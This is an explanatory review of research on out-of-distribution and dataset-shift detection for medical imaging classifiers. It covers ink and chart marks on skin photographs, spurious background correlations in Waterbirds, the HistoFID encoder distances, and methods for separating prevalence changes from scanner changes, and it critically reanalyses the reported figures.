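The best-known result is for the Mahalanobis score, whose AUROC was 31.5% higher on red ink than on black. This is probably a relative difference. The reported averages imply an AUROC of about 77.0 for red ink, so a relative difference would put black ink at about 58.5, roughly 18 points lower. An absolute difference of 31.5 points would put black ink at 45.5, which is below chance. The other three inks, including black, have a combined AUROC of 63.6, so purple, the most common of the three, would then have to be at about 74, almost as high as red.

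Red and green ink each appear alone in only 22 photographs, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. Anthony and colleagues found a significant difference between red and green across 25 trained classifiers (p = 3.28 × 10⁻⁶). But the comparison used the same marked photographs for every classifier, so it shows that the result holds for other training runs without showing that it holds for other red marks. With 22 photographs, the standard error of an AUROC near 77 is about six points.

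They also chose the best configuration separately for each kind of mark. For the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-18, they picked the best of 66 layers, and with only 22 photographs that choice is more likely to benefit from chance. The comparison of red with green avoids this problem because it used the same layer for both.

### Recoloured charts and darkened hearts

The sample of charts is much larger, with about 950 photographs in similar colours and 1,190 in dissimilar ones. Anthony and colleagues left out charts that covered 10% or more of the picture, because detectors found those almost perfectly in any colour. On the rest, the Mahalanobis score reached 96.7 for similar colours and 95.4 for dissimilar ones, a far smaller gap than for ink.

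Red charts might differ from blue ones in more than colour, for instance because different clinics used them. To test the effect of colour separately, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts and kept their texture. When they turned the red, orange and yellow charts black, the AUROC fell from 96.7 to 93.8. When they gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, it rose from 95.4 to 96.1. Colour itself therefore affects detection, but recolouring can also have side effects. For the nearest-neighbour score, both changes lowered the AUROC, but more for charts turned black (from 91.3 to 85.9) than for charts given the lesion colour (from 90.6 to 89.0).

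A second control changed the training images instead of the marks. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. They trained a second set of classifiers on the same X-rays after darkening the heart region. Then they added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. With bright hearts in training, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was on average 6.31% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. With dark hearts, it was 4.28% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

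This is the best evidence that the effect depends on the training data as well as the mark. Anthony and colleagues attribute it to the classifier's region of interest, the part of the image it uses for diagnosis. But darkening every heart also changes how often dark pixels occur in training. Deep SVDD, a detector that trains its own encoder without diagnosis labels and so has no diagnostic region of interest, also did worse on dissimilar colours. Familiarity with certain colours may therefore explain part of the effect.

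Tests on factory photographs of pills and metal nuts marked with ink gave results in the same direction but add little evidence. They used only 6 to 12 marked images per colour, and for the nuts, the similar colour is blue according to the colour measurements but black according to the captions to the results.

### How the Mahalanobis distance discounts colour

To compute the Mahalanobis score, a detector averages each channel of a layer over all positions in the image, which gives a list of features z. For each class c it needs the mean μ_c of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance to class c is

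D_c(x) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest of these values over all classes. A high value marks an unusual image.

The inverse matrix divides each squared displacement by the variance in that direction. Suppose a mark moves the features by 5. If the training features have a variance of 100 in that direction, this adds 5²/100 = 0.25 to the squared distance, and even a move of 20 would add only 4. If the variance is 1, a move of 5 adds 25. In a layer with 64 normally distributed features, ordinary images have a squared distance of about 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. An extra 0.25 is therefore negligible, while an extra 25 is more than two standard deviations.

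Anthony and colleagues propose that colour lies mostly in directions of high variance, since skin and lesions already vary widely in colour. They tested this with principal component analysis, which gives directions v_k and the variance λ_k of the training features along each. For each direction they computed

I_k = max(A_k, 1 − A_k)

where A_k is the AUROC for telling similar from dissimilar marks by their position along v_k. I_k therefore runs from 0.5 to 1. In an early layer of a ResNet-18, the rank correlation between I_k and log λ_k was 0.47, so directions with more variance did tend to separate the colours better.

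This explains why a large difference in colour adds little to the distance, but not why black ink scores lower than red. A displacement in a high-variance direction still raises the squared distance slightly on average. To score lower, black ink must also move the features less in the low-variance directions than red ink does, and the correlation does not show this.

### Feature-based and confidence-based detectors

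Anthony and colleagues call a detector confidence-based if it uses the classifier's output or penultimate layer, and feature-based if it uses only other hidden-layer features. On the real ink and charts, AUROC was on average 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones with feature-based detectors, and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based detectors.

| Detector | Type | Red ink | Other inks | Charts, similar colours | Charts, dissimilar colours |
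|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Feature | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | Feature | 85.7 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Feature norm | Feature | 75.1 | 52.9 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| MSP | Confidence | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| ViM | Confidence | 75.3 | 74.5 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

*AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18, with the best configuration for each kind of mark. The feature norm is the length of the feature list. The red-ink values follow from the reported average gaps.*

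Red ink appears in less than 1% of the photographs with ink of a single colour. On the rest, MSP is about five points better than the Mahalanobis score, so the detector in the headline result is the worse choice for almost all the ink in this collection. But on charts, the Mahalanobis score is much better than MSP, which is only slightly better than chance.

MSP's small colour gap does not make it a good detector of marks, partly because a mark can make the classifier more confident. MSP flags images on which the classifier has low confidence, so it misses marks that have this effect. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) showed this in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, where they trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations. For each of 478 marked images, they made a copy with the mark covered by pixels from the same image, then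 compared the two versions. The classifier was sometimes more confident on the marked version, for example when the mark happened to resemble a pattern that the classifier associates with a disease.

On a ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score detected rulers with an AUROC of 76.9, compared with 49.3 for MSP. For annotations, the AUROCs were 77.1 and 55.8. But MSP was better at separating correct from wrong diagnoses, with 64.0 against 62.1 on the skin images and 66.3 against 52.7 on the ultrasound images. This matches the results on ImageNet, where MSP was the best score for finding errors.

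Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both scores, first discarding images with a high Mahalanobis distance and then those with low confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer came from marked images, but the team had to discard more images than with either score alone.

### The best layer depends on the mark

The results in the table depend on already knowing the best layer for each mark. In the supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony and colleagues plot the Mahalanobis score's AUROC for every layer of a ResNet-18. Red ink is easier to detect than purple or black in most layers, but in some the advantage disappears, so a study that tested only one of those layers would have found no effect.

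Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) found in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* that no single layer is best for detecting every mark. They added grey squares or white rings to chest X-rays, and detection of the two shapes peaked at different depths of the network. When they weighted the layers to suit one shape, detection of the other got worse. The 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that the best layer for one mark can be the worst for another.

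Real shifts gave similar results. One classifier was trained on X-rays without pacemakers or other devices, and another only on X-rays of men. On a ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score detected pacemakers best after the network's 51st operation (AUROC 75.1) and X-rays of women best after the 44th (AUROC 72.2). At the last hidden layer, where researchers most often use the score, the AUROCs were only 57.1 and 55.6.

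A team has to choose its layers before it knows which marks will appear. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore divided the network into four sections, ran a detector on each, and flagged an image if any detector did. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of shifted images and the share of ordinary images judged correctly) was 71.4% across two shifts, pacemakers and women's X-rays, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. They tuned the thresholds on these same shifts, so a team could expect 71.4% at most.

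### Colour jitter and projection

Anthony and colleagues tried two ways of making detection depend less on the mark's colour. The first, colour jitter, randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images so that the classifier relies less on these properties. The light version changes each by up to 20% and the heavy version by up to 80%.

Light jitter lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.1 points. It raised the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC from 85.7 to 90.1 on red ink and from 70.1 to 77.3 on the other inks. But the AUROC of DICE, which uses only the most important connections of the last layer, fell from 69.0 to 61.8 on red ink and hardly changed on the other inks. GRAM, which compares correlations between features, lost about 13 points on both red ink and the other inks.

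Heavy jitter raised the feature norm's AUROC on the other inks from 52.9 to 68.1 but barely changed it on red ink. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points. A clinic that used it would have to accept more wrong diagnoses across all its patients to better detect marks that appear on some of them.

The second remedy leaves the classifier alone and removes directions from its features. Anthony and colleagues take the five directions with the highest I_k, which they call the nuisance subspace, and put them in the columns of a matrix U. The detector then uses

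z′ = (I − UUᵀ) z

where I is the identity matrix. They found the directions with the charts and tested the result on ink, so the method did not depend on having seen the marks it was tested on. It clearly narrowed the gap between red and other inks for several feature-based detectors, including the Mahalanobis score, and took hardly any extra computing time. It did not help every detector, and removing 2, 10 or 20 directions worked less well than removing five.

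Finding U requires images of marks that somebody has sorted by colour. A team with such images could also train a classifier to recognize the marks, although a classifier trained on charts might not work on ink. The projection also makes the detector invariant to any change that moves the features only along the five removed directions, as a new camera's tint might.

### Whether the ink harms the classifier

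The classifier's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink than on ordinary ones, and 9 points lower on those with black ink. In their conference slides, Anthony and colleagues give its overall accuracy as 90.8% on ordinary images and 74.3% on out-of-distribution ones. The second figure is close to the average for purple and black ink, weighted by the number of photographs. If a drop of up to ten points counts as harmless, black ink is just within the limit and purple ink is harmful.

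These figures compare different lesions, however. If doctors mainly mark lesions that are hard to judge, the classifier might do badly on them even without the ink. Anthony and Kamnitsas's 2024 method of covering the mark and repeating the diagnosis would separate the two causes, but the 2026 study did not apply it to ink. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether to trust the diagnosis, because the classifier is less reliable on these photographs in both cases. It does matter when deciding how to fix the problem, because telling doctors to stop using purple ink would not help if the lesions are responsible.

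The Mahalanobis score does not reliably separate the harmful ink from the harmless ink. Across the four colours, its AUROC correlated only weakly with the classifier's accuracy (r = 0.39), and four points are too few to establish any relation. At a threshold that rejects 20% of ordinary photographs, the Mahalanobis score accepts about 64% of photographs with green, purple or black ink, and MSP accepts about 52%. Most of these photographs have purple ink, which lowers accuracy the most.

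A detector that discounts colour therefore raises fewer alarms when lighting or skin tone changes without affecting the diagnosis, but it also misses marks it could have detected by their colour. Anthony and colleagues argue that a detector should flag some marked photographs even when the diagnosis is right, because a mark can hide the evidence needed for a sound decision. This conflicts with the full-spectrum rule of accepting known classes in any style. In the 2024 study, Anthony and Kamnitsas found images that the classifier diagnosed correctly only while the mark was present, which supports this concern. Such diagnoses were more common among the marked images that MSP accepted than among all marked images. A team that measured only accuracy would count them as successes, although the classifier could fail on similar images once the clinic changed how it marks them.

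## Background: birds on land and water, and coloured digits

The skin classifiers had seen no ink in training, but every training photograph has a background, and the background is often correlated with the label. Most photographs of ducks, for example, also show water. This kind of link between the label and a nuisance factor is called a spurious correlation. A classifier can learn to recognize the water instead of the duck and still do well on test images with the same correlation. A detector that uses this classifier's features or outputs may then accept a boat on a lake as familiar. This error comes from the background's link with the label, whereas generative likelihoods are higher for images with large plain backgrounds because those pixels are easy to predict.

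### Empty scenes and unrelated images

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured how much such a correlation weakens detection. Their main experiment used Waterbirds, a collection that combines bird photographs from CUB with scenes of land or water. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied the share r of birds that appear on their usual background:

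r = P(water | waterbird) = P(land | landbird)

At r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the bird. At r = 0.9 it is a good clue.

A second experiment used the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds. The usual colours were red and purple for zeros, and green and pink for ones. Again, 50%, 70% or 90% of each class appeared on its usual background.

Ming and colleagues then tested each classifier on two kinds of image that it should reject. The first kind had a familiar background but no known object (land and water scenes without birds, or other digits on the same colours). The second kind, such as house numbers or textures, was unrelated to the training data. They set the energy score's threshold so that 95% of known images passed, then counted how many of the images that should be rejected also passed.

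| Share of each class on its usual background | Scenes without birds | Unrelated images (bird classifier) | Other digits on the same colours | Unrelated images (digit classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 59.9% | 19.2% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

*Share of images that the detector wrongly accepts. Values for unrelated images are averages over three collections.*

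The classifiers did learn the background. On average, the bird classifier labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. Its accuracy on ordinary test images fell only slightly, from 96.9% without a correlation to 94.7% with the strongest one, so a team that checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect the detector.

The digits are better evidence than the birds for the effect of the correlation. Results for the empty scenes varied widely between the four training runs, and the rise from 59.9% to 74.4% is only about 1.6 standard errors. For the digits, the rise from 5.4% to 30.5% is almost five standard errors. Most empty scenes also passed when there was no correlation, so the correlation explains only part of the failure.

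### Detectors that use features

Ming and colleagues also compared five detectors. ODIN is a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image first.

| Detector | Uses | Scenes without birds | Unrelated images (birds) | Other digits | Unrelated images (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Outputs | 74.7% | 47.5% | 43.0% | 3.2% |
| ODIN | Outputs | 77.3% | 34.1% | 38.1% | 1.9% |
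| Energy | Outputs | 74.2% | 37.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 69.4% | 0.8% | 15.0% | under 0.1% |
| GRAM | Features | 58.3% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |

*Share of images wrongly accepted, with 70% of the birds and 90% of the digits on their usual backgrounds.*

Feature-based scores detect almost all unrelated images but miss more than half of the empty scenes. Their advantage over output-based scores may also depend on which layers are used. Ming and colleagues combined all layers, which requires examples of shifted images for tuning. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) repeated the experiments with the Mahalanobis score on the penultimate layer only, and on Waterbirds it could do worse than output-based scores.

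### How one classifier produces two errors

A toy classifier shows how learning to rely on the background can cause both missed and unwanted alarms. Its score is t = s + b. The bird contributes s = 3 for a waterbird, −3 for a landbird and 0 if there is no bird. The background contributes b = 3 for water, −3 for land and 0 for anything else. The classifier's probability of "waterbird" is 1/(1 + e^−t).

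A waterbird on water has an MSP of 0.998, and an empty water scene has 0.953. A waterbird on land has only 0.5, because the contributions of the bird and the background cancel. Any threshold that rejects the empty scene therefore also rejects the waterbird on land. If 10% of the known birds are on the wrong background, a threshold that accepts 95% of known birds must accept some with an MSP of 0.5, the lowest possible value, so every image passes. This may help explain why even unrelated images passed more often as the correlation grew.

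| | Familiar background | Rare or new background |
|---|---|---|
| Known bird | Should pass. Measured only for all known birds together, of which 95% pass by design. | May trigger an alarm. Inferred, not measured. |
| No known bird | May pass. Measured: 60% to 74% of empty scenes pass. | More likely to trigger an alarm. Measured: 19% to 51% of unrelated images pass. |

*The two errors are in the top right and bottom left cells. The measured rates are for the energy score on Waterbirds.*

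Ming and colleagues did not report alarms on known birds separately for each background, so the top right cell is inferred. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) also illustrates that error, but only with artificial points. As with sketches of known classes, whether such an alarm is unwanted depends on the team's goal. The toy classifier does no better than chance on waterbirds on land, so the alarm is useful to a team that wants to catch wrong answers.

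### Training a classifier to ignore the background

Ming and colleagues tried five training methods meant to make a classifier rely on the same evidence in every environment (here, land and water backgrounds). None improved detection much. With 70% of the birds on their usual background, the energy score's AUROC on empty scenes was 81.0 with ordinary training and 82.9 with the best of the five methods.

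They offer a mathematical reason. With few environments and many background properties, some combination u of these properties can predict the label equally well in every environment, so a classifier that uses u passes the test of invariance. For an image without any useful evidence about the bird, its output is

P(waterbird) = σ(2βu + log(η / (1 − η)))

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), η is the share of waterbirds and β measures how well u predicts the label. With η = 0.5 and β = 1, a background with u = 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence.

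Zhang and Ranganath point to a simpler problem, which is that the environments were defined by background alone. The methods therefore never saw the link between bird and background change. Their own remedy removes this link from the training data by giving each image the weight

w = p(y) / p(y | z)

where y is the label and z the background. Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds and 90% of each class is on its usual background. A waterbird on water then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. After weighting, both groups count equally, and the background no longer helps to predict the bird.

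With 70% of the birds on their usual background, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC on empty scenes from 82.1 to 86.9. Zhang and Ranganath report that this gain is statistically significant. The gain is about two standard errors, assuming the runs are independent. Zhang and Ranganath also found that Waterbirds results depend on the random seed used to generate the images.

For feature-based detectors, they add a penalty on the mutual information between the background and the combination of features and label, which is zero only when the background is independent of that combination. They compute the penalty on the reweighted data because bird and background are correlated in the original data, so removing all information about the background there would also remove some information about the bird. The penalty generally improved the Mahalanobis score, but not on the coloured digits.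 It also made the features less informative about the background, though not fully independent of it.

The method requires knowing the nuisance factor in advance, but it doesn't always need a label for it. On Waterbirds, the outer border of each picture worked about as well as the true background label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the training method, similarly used the parts of chest X-rays outside the lungs. Some such knowledge is necessary. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves that a learner cannot determine from the training data alone which correlations will break.

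### When the deployed model relies on the background

A detector whose features record only the bird cannot detect a shift that changes only the background, at any batch size, even if the shift harms a deployed model that uses the background. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of birds on their usual background and 30% of the others. If the share of birds on their usual background falls from 90% to 50%, the classifier's error rate rises from 4.8% to 16%. This rise of 11.2 percentage points is harmful if the tolerance is ten.

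Adding a separate test for the background would not be enough to detect this shift. If the two classes are equally common, waterbirds and water backgrounds each appear in half of the pictures both before and after the shift, and only their pairing changes. Detecting that change takes a joint test, such as MMD, on features that keep both the bird and the background. The deployed model's outputs may also reveal it. In the toy example, the share of images with an MSP of 0.5 would rise from 10% to 50%.

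The objection is much weaker if the team also deploys the classifier trained to ignore the background, since a change of background then does less harm. Zhang and Ranganath tested this arrangement. They did not test such a detector alongside an ordinary classifier, so the objection rests on the definition of invariance, not on an experiment. In practice, the traces of background left in their features might still trigger an alarm in a large batch, but a team could hardly rely on that.

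### Large pretrained encoders

Ming and colleagues continued training a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. Zohrabi and colleagues left the pretrained encoders unchanged and used the biased images only to fit the classifier or detector on top. They tested ten encoders, including DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels.

They also propose a detector, SPROD, that measures the distance from an image's features to the average features of each class. It first uses these averages to classify the training images, then computes separate averages for the misclassified images in each class. On Waterbirds, this should produce an average for waterbirds on land.

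| Detector | Birds, ResNet-50 | Birds, DINOv2 | Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 24 animals, ResNet-50 | 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 80.1 | 46.0 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 99.1 | 57.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 98.6 | 99.3 | 54.5 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| SPROD | 98.8 | 99.6 | 61.6 | 82.1 | 85.3 |

*AUROC in percent for images that share a familiar background or other spurious property but contain no known class. In the bird training data, 90% of each class is on its usual background.*

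The earlier difficulty of detecting empty scenes in the bird data has largely disappeared. With the nearest-neighbour score on ResNet-50 features, a threshold that accepts 95% of known birds accepts only 4.8% of empty scenes. No step removed background information from these features, so detection does not require invariance to the background, as long as the features also keep plenty of information about the bird. Further training on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based detectors, presumably because the encoder lost information that did not help to separate the two classes.

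MSP still performs poorly on the birds even when the encoder is unchanged. A two-class classifier reduces all the features to a single difference between logits, which can barely represent an input that belongs to neither class. With 24 or 100 classes, MSP equals or beats the nearest-neighbour score, so results on Waterbirds overstate the advantage of feature-based scores.

The hair-colour task remains unsolved. The classifier separates blond from other hair in portraits where hair colour is correlated with gender, and the detector should reject images of bald men. No detector gets far above chance with ResNet-50, and the nearest-neighbour score falls to 43.4 with DINOv2. The task is questionable because a bald man arguably belongs in the class "not blond".

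Models trained on images and text can also detect the empty scenes without any training on Waterbirds. One method compares each image with the names of the known classes in CLIP's feature space. Zohrabi and colleagues list AUROCs of 90.3, 93.3 and 98.4 for this method, each from a different paper, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

Such models also associate objects with backgrounds. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), CLIP labelled one picture "water ouzel", a bird that lives by streams, because of the surrounding water. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to misleading cues than ordinary linear classifiers, and larger versions did better. In *SpurLens* (2025), every multimodal language model tested on Waterbirds did worse when the background did not match the bird, although the artificial look of the pasted birds may have caused some of the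 errors.

A skewed reference set can also reintroduce the correlation. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) presents a method that detects a vision-language model's errors by comparing each image with averages of labelled examples. When the examples came from the biased Waterbirds training images, the method still beat MSP, but by a smaller margin.

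## Another hospital: the same difference measured through different encoders

When a model is used at another hospital, the scanners, stains and patients differ, and often so does the share of patients with the disease. Teams that monitor such a model usually compare features from a pretrained encoder, and several encoders are available for tissue images. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between the same two sets of breast-tissue images with six encoders.

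One set came from a private archive of about 500,000 tiles, small square crops of 2,119 microscope slides. The other came from 100 slides in TCGA, a public cancer archive. Five of the encoders were trained on tissue images and one, Inception-v3, on ordinary photographs from ImageNet.

### The Fréchet distance and its floor

The Fréchet distance treats each set of features as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

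FD(X, Y) = ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + Tr(Σ_X + Σ_Y − 2(Σ_X Σ_Y)^{1/2})

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Multiplying every feature by 10 therefore multiplies the distance by 100, even though the images have not changed.

Two halves of one archive should be at a distance of about zero. With 25,000 tiles in each half, the distance was 5.9 with Phikon-v2 and 175.2 with Virchow2. Means and covariances estimated from finite samples never match exactly, and the size of the mismatch depends on the scale and spread of each encoder's features. Bhat and colleagues call this distance the encoder's floor, and divide every other distance by it:

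r = FD(new tiles, reference tiles) / FD(one half of the reference, the other half)

| Encoder | Floor | Raw distance between archives | Distance between archives, in floors | Stain change, in floors | Similarity after a 90° turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 14.7 | 256 | 17.4 | 3.7 | 0.98 |
| Phikon-v2 | 5.9 | 98 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 0.72 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.5 | 139 | 16.3 | 3.3 | 0.85 |
| UNI2-h | 35.9 | 280 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
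| Virchow2 | 175.2 | 1,332 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 123.7 | 903 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 0.92 |

*Results from Bhat and colleagues. The raw distances are the product of the floor and the ratio. The last column is the cosine between the features of a tile and those of the same tile after the turn.*

If a team set its alarm threshold at a raw distance of 100, Virchow2 would trigger an alarm for two halves of one archive, while Phikon-v2 would not trigger one for two different archives. Dividing each distance by its encoder's floor removes this problem. The raw distance between the two archives is about 14 times as large with Virchow2 as with Phikon-v2, but less than half as large after the division.

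The division also makes the results from different encoders more similar. For the comparison between archives, the standard deviation across encoders fell from 0.99 to 0.42 of the mean. Within one archive it fell from 1.19 to 0.13, but that is weak evidence for the method, because the numerator and denominator are then both distances between samples of the same archive.

The archives are 16 to 17 floors apart with CONCH, Phikon-v2 and Inception-v3, and 7 to 8 with UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath. Bhat and colleagues attribute the lower values to invariance, since the last three encoders are larger and learned from hundreds of millions to billions of tiles. The training method alone cannot explain the split, because Phikon-v2 was also trained with DINOv2, as those three were.

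An encoder may also have a low ratio because its features are noisy, which raises the floor, rather than because the new hospital hardly changes them. If the floor is only sampling error, as Bhat and colleagues describe it, doubling the sample to 50,000 tiles would halve it. A ratio of 17 would then rise to about 33, and a ratio of 7.5 to about 14. The ratio therefore measures how large a shift is relative to sampling noise at a given sample size.

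The private archive also includes slides stained for particular proteins. Two standard colour normalisation methods hardly reduced its distance to TCGA and sometimes increased it. Bhat and colleagues conclude that the two archives differ in tissue and choice of stains as well as in colour.

### Stain, rotation and blur

To isolate the effect of the stain, the researchers altered it artificially on the same tiles. The split between encoders persisted, with 3.3 to 3.7 floors for the more sensitive ones and 2.3 to 2.6 for the others. Because the tissue was identical, its content cannot explain this smaller gap.

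An encoder's sensitivity to stain does not predict its sensitivity to other changes. A slice of tissue has no natural upright position, so rotating the tile should not matter. Rotation hardly affects the features of CONCH, the encoder with the highest ratio between archives, but it changes those of UNI2-h and Phikon-v2 considerably.

Bhat and colleagues also applied 25 alterations to 1,000 tiles and rescaled the distances for each encoder so that the mildest alteration scored 0 and the most disruptive scored 1. Changing the hue scored at most 0.11 with any encoder. Blur scored 0.42 with Inception-v3 and 0.03 with Virchow2 and Phikon-v2. Speckled noise was the most disruptive of the listed alterations for five encoders, and for Prov-GigaPath it was strong JPEG compression. Because each encoder has its own scale, the scores only compare alterations within one encoder, and a 0.03 with one could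 be a larger distance than a 0.42 with another.

Pooling tiles also hides changes in how tissue types are distributed among slides. Bhat and colleagues built two collections with the same overall mix of tissue, but each slide contained a single type in the first collection and both types in the second. The distance between the pooled tiles stayed at the floor, 0.026. CHIEF, a network that turns all the tiles of a slide into one list of features, gave a distance of 8.36. Their headline figure of a 320-fold increase divides raw distances from two different feature spaces, but their own floors are evidence against making that comparison. With a second slide-level network, the distance did not rise.

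### No measure of diagnosis

*HistoFID* does not measure how the difference between hospitals affects a diagnostic model, so it cannot settle whether 17 floors or 7 is the better reading. Two pathologists ranked altered images by their similarity to an original, and their rankings agreed closely with the distances computed with Phikon-v2, Virchow2 and Inception-v3 (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.96). Encoders from both sides of the split therefore order the alterations much as a pathologist does. But an image can look different without being harder to diagnose, and nobody recorded whether the alterations changed a diagnosis.

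The work is a preprint whose lead authors are employees of Turocrates.ai, and it also promotes that company's image-compression product. It recommends using a sensitive encoder to look for scanner changes and a more invariant one to measure something that such changes should not affect. This is reasonable if the team has checked its encoder against the change it cares about.

### Telling more disease from a new scanner

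A distance does not show how much of the difference comes from the scanner and how much from the patients. The distinction matters because a team can often correct for a higher share of ill patients by adjusting the model's output probabilities, but the same adjustment after a change of scanner can make those probabilities worse. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) use two representations at once to separate the two causes.

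One representation is the diagnostic model's own output. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the probabilities for each class between reference and new images. The other representation comes from a self-supervised encoder, trained on images without diagnosis labels. Its features are reduced to 32 principal components and compared using the maximum mean discrepancy. A Bonferroni correction covers all the tests.

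If either representation triggers an alarm, the method uses the model's outputs to estimate the share of each diagnosis in the new batch. It then resamples the reference images to match those shares. Suppose 10% of 2,000 reference X-rays show pneumonia and the estimate for the new batch is 30%. The matched reference set would contain 600 X-rays with pneumonia and 1,400 without. The method then repeats the tests against this set.

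| Features after matching | Outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No longer differ | Not needed | Change in prevalence |
| Still differ | Differed before matching, agree afterwards | Change in prevalence and in the images |
| Still differ | Any other pattern | Change in the images only |

*How Roschewitz and colleagues identify the shift.*

They tested this on two collections of chest X-rays (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), the EMBED mammograms and a mixture of three collections of retinal photographs. For each setting, they drew 200 samples and counted how often the method was correct. With 500 images (for mammograms, 250 examinations of four images each), the method identified changes in prevalence 85% of the time and changes of scanner or source 89% of the time. With 1,000 images, it identified changes in prevalence 95% of the time.

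Mixed shifts were harder, averaging 85% with 1,000 images. Results ranged from 100% for retinal photographs from new sources to 75% for PadChest when both the share of women and the prevalence changed.

The detection rates show why both representations are needed. Tests on the outputs detected changes in prevalence best, but they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women among the chest X-rays, which is no better than chance. On mammograms from a different mix of scanners, tests on the outputs detected 25% of the shifts with 250 examinations, while tests on features from every encoder except one with random weights detected at least 80%. Tests on features alone detected fewer than half of the changes in prevalence.

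Self-supervised encoders did best. With 250 images, they detected an average of 85% of the changes in the share of women, and with 1,000 they detected all of them. Encoders trained with labels missed a drop from 44% to 25% women in the RSNA collection even with large samples. An encoder trained without labels on only ImageNet photographs was sometimes better than one trained on the same type of medical image.

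The identification can be wrong because its estimate of prevalence relies on the diagnostic model. Suppose a new scanner makes every lung look slightly cloudier, which raises the model's probabilities of pneumonia. The method may then estimate a higher prevalence, and the outputs may agree once the reference set is matched to that estimate. The method would then report that both the patients and the images have changed, and a team using that result would correct for an increase in disease that never happened.

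The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, as Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge. Their accuracy figures are for identifying the type of shift and do not show how many of the detected shifts led to more wrong diagnoses.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared drift alarms with the performance over time of a classifier for 14 findings. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. One detector used 512 features from an autoencoder, another used the classifier's 14 outputs, and a third combined the two. All three used the maximum mean discrepancy.

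The combined detector, which compared 500 earlier images with 500 later ones at a time, raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived and again when the first wave ended, each time with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, here its ability to rank X-rays with a finding above those without it, hardly changed, so the shift was harmless by that measure. But COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the stable AUROC does not show whether the classifier helped doctors recognise it.

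When Kore and colleagues altered the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but a score that combines precision and sensitivity changed more for some individual findings. A program had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, so changes in how the reports were written could also have affected the performance figures.

They then replaced part of a batch of 4,000 images with images of patients from one group. The combined detector raised an alarm when 5% of the batch was replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35. It took 30% for patients over 65 or inpatients. For men it took 40%, and with 500 images instead of 4,000 the test never came close to raising an alarm. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

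Adding the autoencoder's features to the outputs generally made these tests only slightly more sensitive, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues found features essential. Their chest X-ray classifier predicted only one diagnosis, while the 14 outputs here keep more information about the patient. They also used a different kind of encoder, and an autoencoder trained to rebuild X-rays may give less weight to the differences between patient groups.

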